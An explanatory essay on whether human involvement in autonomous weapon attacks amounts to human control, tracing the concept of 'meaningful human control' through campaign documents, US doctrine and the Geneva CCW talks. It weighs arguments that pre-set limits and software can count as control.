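# Human involvement and human control over autonomous weapons: why critics say they differ, and what treating them as one did to the international debate

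## What "in the loop" and "under control" mean

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, including landmines and some of the guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets faster than a crew could aim. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva, under a United Nations treaty, to discuss whether to restrict such weapons, which diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" or LAWS. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that LAWS still have no agreed definition. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put artificial intelligence into weapons has exposed the same lack of an agreed definition.

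Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns human control, which critics distinguish from human involvement. They say that a person may approve a strike without controlling it, and that people may control a weapon through its design and through limits they set beforehand, even if nobody watches it operate. They therefore reject the common assumption that a weapon is under human control when a person takes part in each attack and out of control when no one does.

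### From finding a target to striking it

American military doctrine breaks an attack into steps, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes from a US Army lawyer's perspective. For a planned target, staff start from the commander's objectives, develop a list of targets, work out which weapons suit them, get the commander's decision, carry out the attack and assess the result. For an unexpected target, they use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

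Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck that might be carrying a rocket launcher (find). Analysts then identify the truck and pinpoint its location (fix) and keep it in view (track). Someone selects it for attack and chooses a weapon (target), a crew fires (engage), and staff check what the strike did (assess). A person can be involved at any of these steps, by identifying the truck, approving the attack, firing the weapon or calling the strike off. People also shape the attack long before the truck appears, when engineers design and test the weapon and when a commander decides where and for how long to use it.

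Software can take over the same steps one at a time. At Project Convergence, a US military technology demonstration, in 2020, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from many sources, a program called Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a system called FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons. None of them fires a weapon, and they count as decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve. DiNapoli notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore does not cover them.

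An autonomous weapon performs the middle of the sequence itself. It carries a target profile, which describes what to attack in terms its sensors can register, and it applies force when the sensor data match that profile. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the core of the problem. Users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, when they switch it on, whereas users of an ordinary missile pick a particular target, time and place, though they may be mistaken about them.

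Activation is thus the natural dividing line. Before it, people can set limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. After it, they can exercise live control, meaning control while the weapon is selecting and engaging targets. Lawyers disagree about when the "attack" begins. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On another view, it begins only when the weapon detects or selects something. If the attack begins at activation and the weapon searches for ten hours, the attack lasts all ten hours, and the attacker's legal duties apply throughout.

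### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for a person's place in this sequence comes from engineering, where a "loop" is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. DiNapoli traces the shorthand to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers on weapons now distinguish three positions for the person.

A person is in the loop when they must approve each engagement. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described robotic sentry guns as working this way, with the gun detecting and tracking an intruder and people in a command centre deciding whether to fire. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the example of Samsung's SGR-1, which finds its targets with motion detectors but does not fire on its own.

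A person is on the loop when the weapon can act by itself while the person watches and can intervene. For example, active protection systems autonomously defend vehicles against anti-tank rockets and missiles, and an operator can switch them off if the surroundings make them dangerous to use.

Humans are "out of the loop" when no person takes part once the weapon is active. The landmine is the oldest example. The person who lays it can fence the field and put up signs but cannot supervise the explosion.

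American policy has a category for each position: semi-autonomous weapons for in the loop, human-supervised autonomous weapons for on the loop, and full autonomy for out of the loop. The categories match the positions only roughly. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, and so as in the loop, because an operator selected its target, even though nobody intervenes after launch. The directive's definition of "autonomous", quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The directive does not cover mines.

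Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next car. People arguing about weapons also define the loop differently. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, while the American jurist James Baker argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Even when people agree on what the loop covers, "in", "on" and "out of" describe only the person's position, not whether the person understands what is happening or could change it.

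### Involvement and control

Human involvement means that a person takes some part in an attack while it is under way, by choosing the target, approving the strike, watching, or being able to stop it. Human control is a separate idea. It means people's ability to make a weapon's effects match what they intend and what the law allows.

What the law allows depends above all on three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict:

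- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, never at other civilians or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack even a military target if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

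These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, who cannot transfer them to a weapon. Some are hard to meet in advance. Civilian harm and military advantage are not numerical values, and a house full of soldiers stops being a lawful target when the soldiers leave. Some of the experts whom the Stockholm institute and the Red Cross brought together in 2019 thought better technology could one day overcome such problems and reduce the control a user needs during an attack. Others held that the law reserves these judgements to people, however good the technology becomes.

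Writers define control differently but tend to focus on results. DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. Boulanin and colleagues call for reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as the law requires. They list three kinds of measure that can help: restrictions on the weapon, such as its permitted targets and hours of operation; restrictions on the place, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements for people to supervise and intervene. Only the third kind necessarily amounts to human involvement. Firlej and Taeihagh make a related distinction between direct control, which concerns how far a system depends on a human (for instance, whether an operator can override it), and indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust its performance.

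American officials use these terms differently from the critics. The Congressional Research Service explains the American standard of "human judgment over the use of force" as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including decisions made well before an attack. American delegates in Geneva, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, have said that an operator might have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" and still exercise little judgment, if the operator only presses a button by reflex to approve the system's recommendations. This is the critics' point in different words, because the delegates used "control" for something closer to what critics call involvement, and "judgment" for a large part of what critics call control.

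If involvement and control are separate things, they can combine in four ways.

| | People control the weapon's effects | People do not control the weapon's effects |
|---|---|---|
| A person is involved | A sentry gun's operator has time and a clear picture, recognises a farmer and holds fire | An operator presses "fire" every time a light comes on, with no other information |
| No person is involved | A defensive gun runs unwatched for an hour, set to engage only incoming missiles, over an area that its users have cleared of people and aircraft | A landmine in an unmarked field explodes under whoever steps on it |

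Nobody disputes that the sentry operator and the forgotten mine are possible, so the argument depends on the other two cases. The light and the button come from a 2014 paper by Article 36, a British campaign group, and real weapons can come close to that case. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, gives its operator so little time to authorise firing that a former operator described the task as nearing the limits of human reaction. C-RAM may still be under control, because a system that fires only at incoming projectiles may do just what its users intend. But if it is, the operator's button press probably contributes little to that control.

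The unwatched gun is the more contentious of the two. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users may sometimes reasonably rely on limits set in advance, when the targets are military by nature, such as incoming missiles or naval vessels, and will remain so while the weapon runs. But they think the law requires supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. They also reported that, as of 2020, militaries supervised every autonomous weapon in use except mines.

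### Sufficiency and necessity

The common assumption combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The sufficiency claim is that a weapon is under human control whenever a person takes part in the attack. The necessity claim is that a weapon is under human control only if a person takes part. If the first is true, the operator with the light and the button cannot take part without the weapon being under control, as the table describes, and if the second is true, the unwatched gun cannot be under control.

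Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A campaigner who wants human approval for every strike, and says the person approving needs time and good information, treats human involvement as necessary for control but not sufficient. A defence ministry that counts any supervised weapon as controlled, but would also trust a well-tested weapon to run alone, treats involvement as sufficient but not necessary.

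If the sufficiency claim is false, governments could comply with a treaty that requires human approval of each strike while machines in effect choose the targets. If the necessity claim is false, a ban on all weapons that operate without a person watching would outlaw some that people do control.

Another problem with the claim that control requires human involvement is that a definition can make it true. DiNapoli compares four proposed definitions of "meaningful human control", the standard that Article 36 put forward in 2013 and that states have never defined. Three of them require that a person be able to intervene. Under those three, the unwatched gun is not under meaningful human control, whatever its record. Whether control requires involvement is a question about the world only if the definition of control leaves it open.

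### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have argued over these terms mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. It opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1983 and, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), has 128 states parties. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began under the CCW in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts has continued the work since 2017.

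The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state party objects. A single government can block a proposal that all the others support, or hold out for a weaker word, as Russia did over "negotiate" in November 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). This gives drafters a reason to choose phrases that governments can read in different ways, such as "human control." One delegation can take that phrase to mean a person approving each strike, and another to mean careful testing and a restricted area of use.

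### What each kind of evidence can settle

Campaign documents and government papers can show who treated human involvement as the same thing as human control, when they did so, and whether they claimed that involvement was enough for control, necessary for it, or both, but they cannot show that the claim is correct.

Because both claims are universal, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute either of them as stated. Argument alone cannot establish how common such counterexamples are. Human involvement might nearly always help, and unwatched weapons might nearly always be harder to control, even if both rules have exceptions.

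Experiments and incidents mostly provide evidence about whether human involvement is sufficient for control. Researchers can ask people to approve a machine's recommendations and measure how often they catch its mistakes, and investigators can reconstruct what operators knew and did when a weapon hit the wrong target. Experiments allow cleaner comparisons but rarely reproduce the pressure of combat. Incidents happen under that pressure, but the records are often secret, and accidents get more study than attacks that an alert operator stopped. Neither source reveals much about whether human involvement is necessary for control, since a person is usually present in both.

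The diplomatic record shows which words governments adopted, which they refused, and what they thought those words committed them to. It is harder to tell from the record why governments took these positions, because one that objects to "human control" may find the phrase confused or may simply want to keep its weapons.

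## What the first campaigners wrote about involvement and control

Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), a handbook for activists, says roboticists and artificial intelligence experts were the first to warn about weapons that would attack without human intervention, more than a decade earlier. One of them was Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In October 2012 ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Article 36 hosted the launch, and some of its staff also belonged to ICRAC.

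These groups said from the start that a person's presence is not enough for control. They were less clear and less united on whether control requires a person to be involved in every attack.

### "Losing Humanity" and its three categories

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on weapons that "could select and engage targets without human intervention". Its summary sorted robotic weapons by "the amount of human involvement in their actions", that is, by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop.

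The scale therefore measures involvement. The words "human control" appear in the summary only in a quotation from Philip Alston, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, who had warned in 2010 about weapons with "decreased levels of human control". Human Rights Watch was working only with the idea of involvement, so it could hardly have equated involvement with control.

It did, however, acknowledge that human involvement can be nominal. Its definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers all out-of-the-loop weapons and those on-the-loop weapons that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". A footnote cites Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought they should have a human override. He wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

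Human Rights Watch applied this test to supervision but not to approval. A robot that fires only on a human command counts as in-the-loop even if the person gives the command without thinking, so the proposed ban would not cover it. Thurnher's remark about a rubber stamp applies at least as well to that robot, but Human Rights Watch used it only to show that an override must be real.

Human Rights Watch's arguments for a ban all concern what is lost when no person is involved. Telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions, which the organisation said a robot could not do. It also argued that compassion can restrain people from killing, and that troops may refuse to fire on their own population. If a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard and arguably unfair to punish the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, and pointless to punish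 the robot. If these arguments succeed, they show that a person is necessary, but not that a person is sufficient, and Human Rights Watch did not claim otherwise.

The organisation described defensive systems that already responded automatically to incoming munitions as "precursors" to fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. The label left open whether people controlled the defensive systems, and if so how.

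### Why Article 36 added "meaningful"

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human authority, as "only a small technical step". It thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

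Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published on the day the campaign launched, compared Britain's promise of human control with its doctrine, which left room for attacks that no person had authorised. Because the promise did not rule out such attacks, it needed to define human control. Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group later said it had coined the phrase, and CNAS (2015), an American think tank, attributed "meaningful human control" to proponents of a ban.

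The paper's explicit target was control from too far away. Somebody would always set the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, Article 36 observed, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It listed three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why an object has come up as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
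- Action: "initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator".
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The demand for action makes control depend on a person taking part in the attack. The demand for information means that taking part is not enough, since an operator who approves a target without knowing why the computer proposed it does not meet that demand.

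Seven months later, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, Article 36 made the denial explicit. It granted that a person may be "in", "on" or "touching" the loop, but added that this "does not in itself ensure that meaningful human control is exercised". The example of an operator who presses "fire" every time a light comes on first appears in this memorandum, before the better-known 2014 version of the paper. In that version, Article 36 (2014) wanted control to be "meaningful not formulaic", and in a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) asked for more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

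### Limits in advance, and a wavering vocabulary

Article 36 also counted limits set in advance as a form of control. Its main example was the sensor-fused weapon, a munition that a commander fires over a chosen area. The weapon's sensors search for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. After launch, the commander cannot choose which object it strikes. The group explained that people still exercise control by programming the target description and by setting the size of the area and the length of the search. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, a commander can be expected to know what else might be hit.

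The 2014 paper added the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Users can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated area. Even so, the rules in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile struck, because the conflict was too complex to rely on the missile's own targeting.

Article 36 did not endorse these weapons. It pointed out that tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published what civilian objects the weapons might mistake for targets. It also feared that better sensors would tempt armed forces to let weapons search wider areas for longer. But it plainly did not think that a weapon escapes human control the moment it picks a target.

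Article 36 was less consistent in its wording than in its thinking. In a single sentence of the 2013 memorandum, it describes how people exercise "human control" over a sensor-fused weapon and then refers to the time during which the weapon "operates independently of human control". The first use of the term covers everything people do to shape the weapon's effects, while the second covers only live control. In 2014 the group went further and listed "human involvement" among terms that "refer to the same or similar concepts" as meaningful human control. A reader who took that list at face value would conclude that involvement and control were the same thing.

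A smaller revision went in the same direction. In 2013 Article 36 asked how far computer programming can "operate as a form of 'human' control". By May 2014 it was asking how far programming can "augment or enable" such control. Under the older wording, a well-programmed weapon might be under human control because of its programming, while the newer wording suggests that programming only assists control that people exercise in some other way.

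### How much one attack may include

In April 2016 Article 36 set out its position most fully, in two papers for the third Geneva meeting. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, wrote one for the group and the other with the political scientist Heather Roff. The joint paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), built the concept of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

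The word "meaningful" marked the gap between these premises, but Moyes did not insist on it. Governments would still have to say what control consists of if the word were "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary". He preferred "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning "rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

Both papers then name four elements of control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human action and the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. Much of this happens before anyone switches a weapon on. Roff and Moyes wrote that control has to operate before, during and after the use of force, beginning with design and training.

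Neither paper requires a person to watch the weapon. Moyes wrote that a system running for a longer period "may" need some capacity for timely intervention. Roff and Moyes accepted intervention by "another system, process, or human", and thought that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds, which is too fast for a person, to days.

The papers require human judgement about each attack. Moyes based this on Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify its targets. They can do this only in the circumstances at the time, so a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement and a way of acting on it. Roff and Moyes added that a general order from high command does not count, because the judgement has to be made at the tactical level, where somebody knows the place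 and time of the attack.

How demanding this is depends on how much a single attack may include. Moyes accepted that one attack can involve strikes on several targets. A weapon that hits the individual vehicles in an armoured group, inside a bounded area the commander knows about, might be carrying out one attack. If the group is scattered over a much wider area, the commander knows less about each vehicle's surroundings, and at some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes conceded that the law does not specify where that point is.

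How much human judgement is required for a gun that defends a base against missiles depends on what counts as one attack. If everything the gun does in an hour over a cleared area is one attack, a single informed decision to switch it on is enough, and nobody has to approve each shot. If every incoming missile begins a new attack, somebody has to judge each one. Moyes and Roff wanted "attack" defined narrowly because they feared that, with autonomous weapons, the term would be stretched until one legal judgement covered a whole operation and hid many unlawful strikes within it. But they set no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so their papers do not establish whether the gun's hour of operation is one attack or many.

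### The 2016 memorandum

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), also written with the Harvard clinic for the same Geneva meeting, is stricter. It describes meaningful human control as "control over the selection and engagement of targets". On that description, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself lacks such control almost by definition, and Human Rights Watch concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee such control. The memorandum quotes Article 36 on when, where and how people use weapons, but does not address Article 36's discussion of search areas and time limits.

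Human Rights Watch linked control to a person's part in the attack more closely than Article 36 had. It wrote that empathy can check killing "only if humans have control over whom to target and when to fire". It said a commander with meaningful control could be held liable because the commander "would choose when weapons fire on targets". It also warned of an accountability gap if weapons selected and engaged targets "without a human in the loop".

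Human Rights Watch's landmine comparison comes closest to equating human involvement with human control. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but permits mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, such as a Claymore without a tripwire. According to Human Rights Watch, "the element of human control" separates the two. The explosive may be identical, so the difference is that a person looks at the scene and decides to detonate.

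Other precedents in the same memorandum also involve people who take part without having control. A person chooses when and where to release a biological or chemical weapon, but cannot control where it spreads afterwards. Human Rights Watch cites the bans on these weapons as bans on weapons that cannot be controlled, and so describes a human decision without control. It also draws on the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Nicaragua alleged that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the contra rebels, selected their targets and planned their operations. The court held that American involvement violated the rule against interference in another state's affairs, but that the United States did not have enough control over the rebels to be responsible for their unlawful acts. The case concerns states and armed groups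 rather than weapons, but it is a leading example of a legal doctrine in which deep involvement falls short of control.

The oldest precedent, a 1907 Hague convention, is awkward for the memorandum for a different reason. The convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Human Rights Watch infers that mines become unacceptably dangerous without human control. But the convention also allowed a mine to stay dangerous for up to an hour with nobody controlling it, because the mine had a built-in time limit. Article 36 had this kind of safeguard in mind when it wrote about short search times.

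### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey's chapter in Hunt's kit shows what the campaign was teaching its activists by 2019. Sharkey grades five arrangements for choosing a target, as "thought tools" rather than a definitive scale.

| Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
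| A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey thus rejects the standard in-the-loop arrangement, in which a machine proposes and a person approves, on the grounds that people tend to accept what a computer suggests. *Losing Humanity* had not objected to that arrangement. Sharkey also rejects any arrangement in which a person does not choose the target. The scale does not account for limits on area or duration, so an unsupervised gun that can fire only at incoming missiles is in the same bottom row as a robot that hunts people.

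### The argument in steps

The campaigners seldom set out their reasoning from start to finish, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The law, accountability and human dignity require people to decide on the use of force against particular targets.
2. A machine that selects and engages targets displaces those decisions.
3. People therefore lack the required control over such a machine.
4. So control requires a person to take part in each attack.

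Campaigners defended the opening premise in several ways. Human Rights Watch stressed that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes judgement, and that reading a stranger's intentions takes empathy. Article 36 made the more unusual argument that the laws of war draw their authority from people who could break them but choose to comply. A machine executing its programming makes no such choice, even if it follows the law perfectly. A simpler argument, based on dignity, was that an inanimate machine cannot understand the value of a life and so should not determine who is killed.

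The two organisations disagree about when a machine displaces human decision-making. Human Rights Watch treats the human decision as gone once a machine selects the target. Moyes denied that machines make legal decisions at all. He argued that they run a process whose results the commander must anticipate when judging whether a planned attack is lawful. If he is right, a tightly limited weapon carries out a human decision, and the machine displaces that decision only when the area, duration or surroundings of the attack go beyond what the commander could foresee. Moyes's account seems better because it also explains why a sensor-fused weapon that searches very briefly troubles people less than a drone that roams for days.

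Concerns about dignity give even less reason to conclude that people lose control when a weapon makes decisions in their place. Suppose a weapon kills only enemy soldiers, as its users intended and the law allows. Someone may still object that a sensor reading determined who died. The objection may be sound, but it is about who ought to decide, and better control over the weapon's effects would not answer it. By calling the missing human decision "control", campaigners made a moral demand sound like a finding about whether the weapon does what people want.

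### Did the campaigners equate the two?

Critics, including the legal scholar Tim McFarland, say that the campaign confused human involvement with human control. Defenders answer that the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude approval given as a formality. Roff sides with the defenders in *Magnifying human confusion*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay from the week after a 2024 conference in Vienna. Roff writes that meaningful human control refers to "a set of processes and rules" and has never meant physically controlling a weapon or pressing a button for every engagement. Roff blames academics, politicians and civil society for the misreading, and considers the idea of a "loop" unhelpful.

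The documents support the defenders on whether involvement is sufficient for control. Human Rights Watch discounted nominal supervision in 2012, Article 36 discounted uninformed approval in 2013, and no founding text claims that a person's presence guarantees control. The defenders' history needs one correction, which concerns why Article 36 first used the word "meaningful". It did so because a government had promised "human control" without defining it, and in the same paper it explicitly objected to people merely setting parameters. Article 36 introduced the example of a person pressing a button seven months later.

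The critics have a good case against Human Rights Watch on whether control requires involvement. According to its memorandum, a person has control only if they select the target and decide when to fire. The critics' case against Article 36 is weaker, but Roff's essay makes the group's position sound looser than it was. Article 36 did not require a human action for every shot, but its 2013 paper did require a positive human action to start each attack. Roff and Moyes themselves wrote that action by a person "seems to be necessary for human control", and said weapons should not move from one attack to another without a human order.

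Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to bring governments to the negotiating table. His 2016 paper describes it as a way to structure a debate rather than conclude one. The vagueness helped the phrase spread, and many governments were soon using some version of it without agreeing on what it meant. It also makes it harder to prove that the campaigners were confused, because a campaigner can leave a term open on purpose without being confused about it.

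### What the slogans passed on

The qualifications mostly stayed in the long documents. In the opening lines of its press release for *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) defined the weapons as able to "choose and fire on targets without human intervention", and the release did not mention the category of merely nominal supervision. Smith (2012), in *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, told newspaper readers of robots able to shoot people "without permission from their human handlers". A reader would naturally infer that requiring permission would solve the problem, although Human Rights Watch warned about rubber stamps in a footnote.

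Detail was also lost between documents issued on the same day for the London launch. *Killer Robots* discussed sensor-fused weapons and the limits that are said to make them lawful. The accompanying press release, Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), said simply that killer robots "would select and attack targets without human control". The word "meaningful" did sometimes appear in press coverage. International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines* quoted Thomas Nash, Article 36's director, calling for "meaningful human control over every individual attack", but the quotation did not explain what would make control meaningful.

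Human Rights Watch used the ideas of human involvement and human control almost interchangeably in its diplomacy. In a memorandum of 13 November 2013, it described weapons that fire "without meaningful human intervention" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The next day, in a statement to the Geneva meeting, it called for "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

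Even the clearest part of *Losing Humanity*, its division of weapons into those with a human in, on or out of the loop, may have contributed to the treatment of involvement and control as one. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, praised the report for making this distinction after a period in which people had confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones. But the three categories were easier to remember and repeat than the report's sentence about supervision so limited that it hardly counts.

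The campaign's central demand, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, further linked human involvement with human control. In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), Article 36 told the Geneva meeting that a duty of meaningful human control would by itself prohibit weapons without it. A year later, in *Recognizing the need for human control* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked governments to focus on human control and, "flowing from this", to agree a ban. Mary Wareham of the campaign later described retaining meaningful human control as the "positive way of framing" the goal of banning fully autonomous weapons. If these are one goal, then banning the weapons secures human control, and a system that waits for an operator's approval appears acceptable. In a later chapter of the handbook that includes Wareham's, Sharkey tells activists that such a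 system may not be acceptable.

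## The argument that a weapon can be controlled with no one watching it

Under Human Rights Watch's 2016 definition, a weapon is under human control only if a person picks the target and decides when to fire. Several writers think they have found a counterexample. The legal scholar Tim McFarland made the most direct case in 2018, on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

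### Software as a stored decision

McFarland begins by describing an autonomous weapon as a weapon connected to a specialised computer, which takes in data from sensors, operators and perhaps other machines, processes it, and sends the weapon instructions. People wrote the computer's software, so it contains a decision process that people defined, though not necessarily the one a soldier would follow in the same situation.

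The next premise is that, barring malfunctions, the software determines everything the weapon does, including whether it starts an attack and how it responds if its surroundings change. In McFarland's view, the weapon makes no decisions of its own because an inanimate object cannot make them. A commander who chooses between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one is therefore choosing between a human decision made "live" during the attack and a decision process that people fixed earlier and a machine executes. McFarland concludes that autonomous control is itself "an exercise of human control", whether or not anyone can oversee the weapon or intervene.

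On this account, people still decide to launch attacks. An operator may choose each target much as before, or may make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software to apply them to individual targets.

The argument is weakest where it moves from causing a behaviour to controlling it. An antipersonnel mine does what its designer built it to do, and its fuse embodies a very simple human decision process, which is to explode if something presses hard enough. If that were enough for control, a forgotten mine in an unmarked field would be under human control, and so would every other weapon that works. A programmer who makes a mistake also causes what the program does. McFarland sets malfunctions aside, but a program with a mistake in it can run exactly as written and still do something nobody wanted.

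It also matters who made the decision stored in the software. One commenter on the post questioned whether a programmer's choice of software architecture can replace an assessment of whether a particular object is a military target. The programmer may know nothing about the town where the weapon is flying, and a commander with that knowledge may not understand the program.

McFarland answers this later in the post with a different and better idea of control. McFarland writes that exercising meaningful human control means using whatever measures are necessary, "whether human or technical", to make an operation match the commander's intent and all the legal and ethical constraints. The forgotten mine fails this test. Under this definition, software is one means of control among several, and whether it is enough depends on what the weapon does where it is used. The argument from human-written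 software therefore shows that a weapon may be under control even though nobody makes a live decision about each target, but it cannot show that any particular autonomous weapon is under control.

The argument is harder to sustain when the weapon learns. Another commenter accepted that programmers control a weapon until it starts learning, but could not see how they control it afterwards. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what the weapon can learn and verify in advance that the results stay within the law. He conceded that there was no full answer yet to some questions, such as whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep the changes within bounds, and whether lawyers should review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends unwatched weapons at length in *Ethics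 and Information Technology*, but excludes those that learn in the field.

Excluding systems that learn in the field removes only part of the difficulty. Developers can train a target-recognition model on examples and freeze it before deployment, but nobody wrote its rules. People chose the examples and the goal, and the training procedure found the rules. Developers therefore know the model largely through tests, which cover only some conditions. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in new circumstances, which war constantly produces.

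### Stones, catapults and missiles that nobody can recall

In a 2014 statement, ICRAC, the roboticists' group that helped found the campaign, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, to be able to react to any change since planning, and to have a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), responding partly to this statement in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argued that armies have attacked without a perfect live picture of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argued that if human control on this definition has hardly ever existed in war, the definition cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

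They regard "fire and forget" missiles as under effective control, even though some cannot be recalled, because trained operators know how the missile behaves and where it performs badly. From cases like this they derive three components of meaningful human control, none of which requires anyone to watch the weapon after launch. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully, and proper design, testing and training must make effective control possible.

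Wood adds that some versions of meaningful human control amount to bans. Requiring direct control over individual attacks would forbid many anti-missile guns and vehicle protection systems, and arguably ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. This criticism applies more to Human Rights Watch than to Article 36, which accepted that one attack can include several strikes.

The thrown rock shows that people can control a weapon they cannot stop. But the thrower picks the target just before letting go, so the example does not show that people can control a weapon without choosing what it hits. Mines and similar weapons are a closer precedent. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor at the University of Copenhagen who defends autonomous weapons, cites the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On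 the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the CAPTOR is not comparable to the weapons that worry critics, which will use artificial intelligence to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. That difference is real, but it concerns how widely a weapon searches and how loosely its users define the target. The CAPTOR may still be a case of control with nobody watching.

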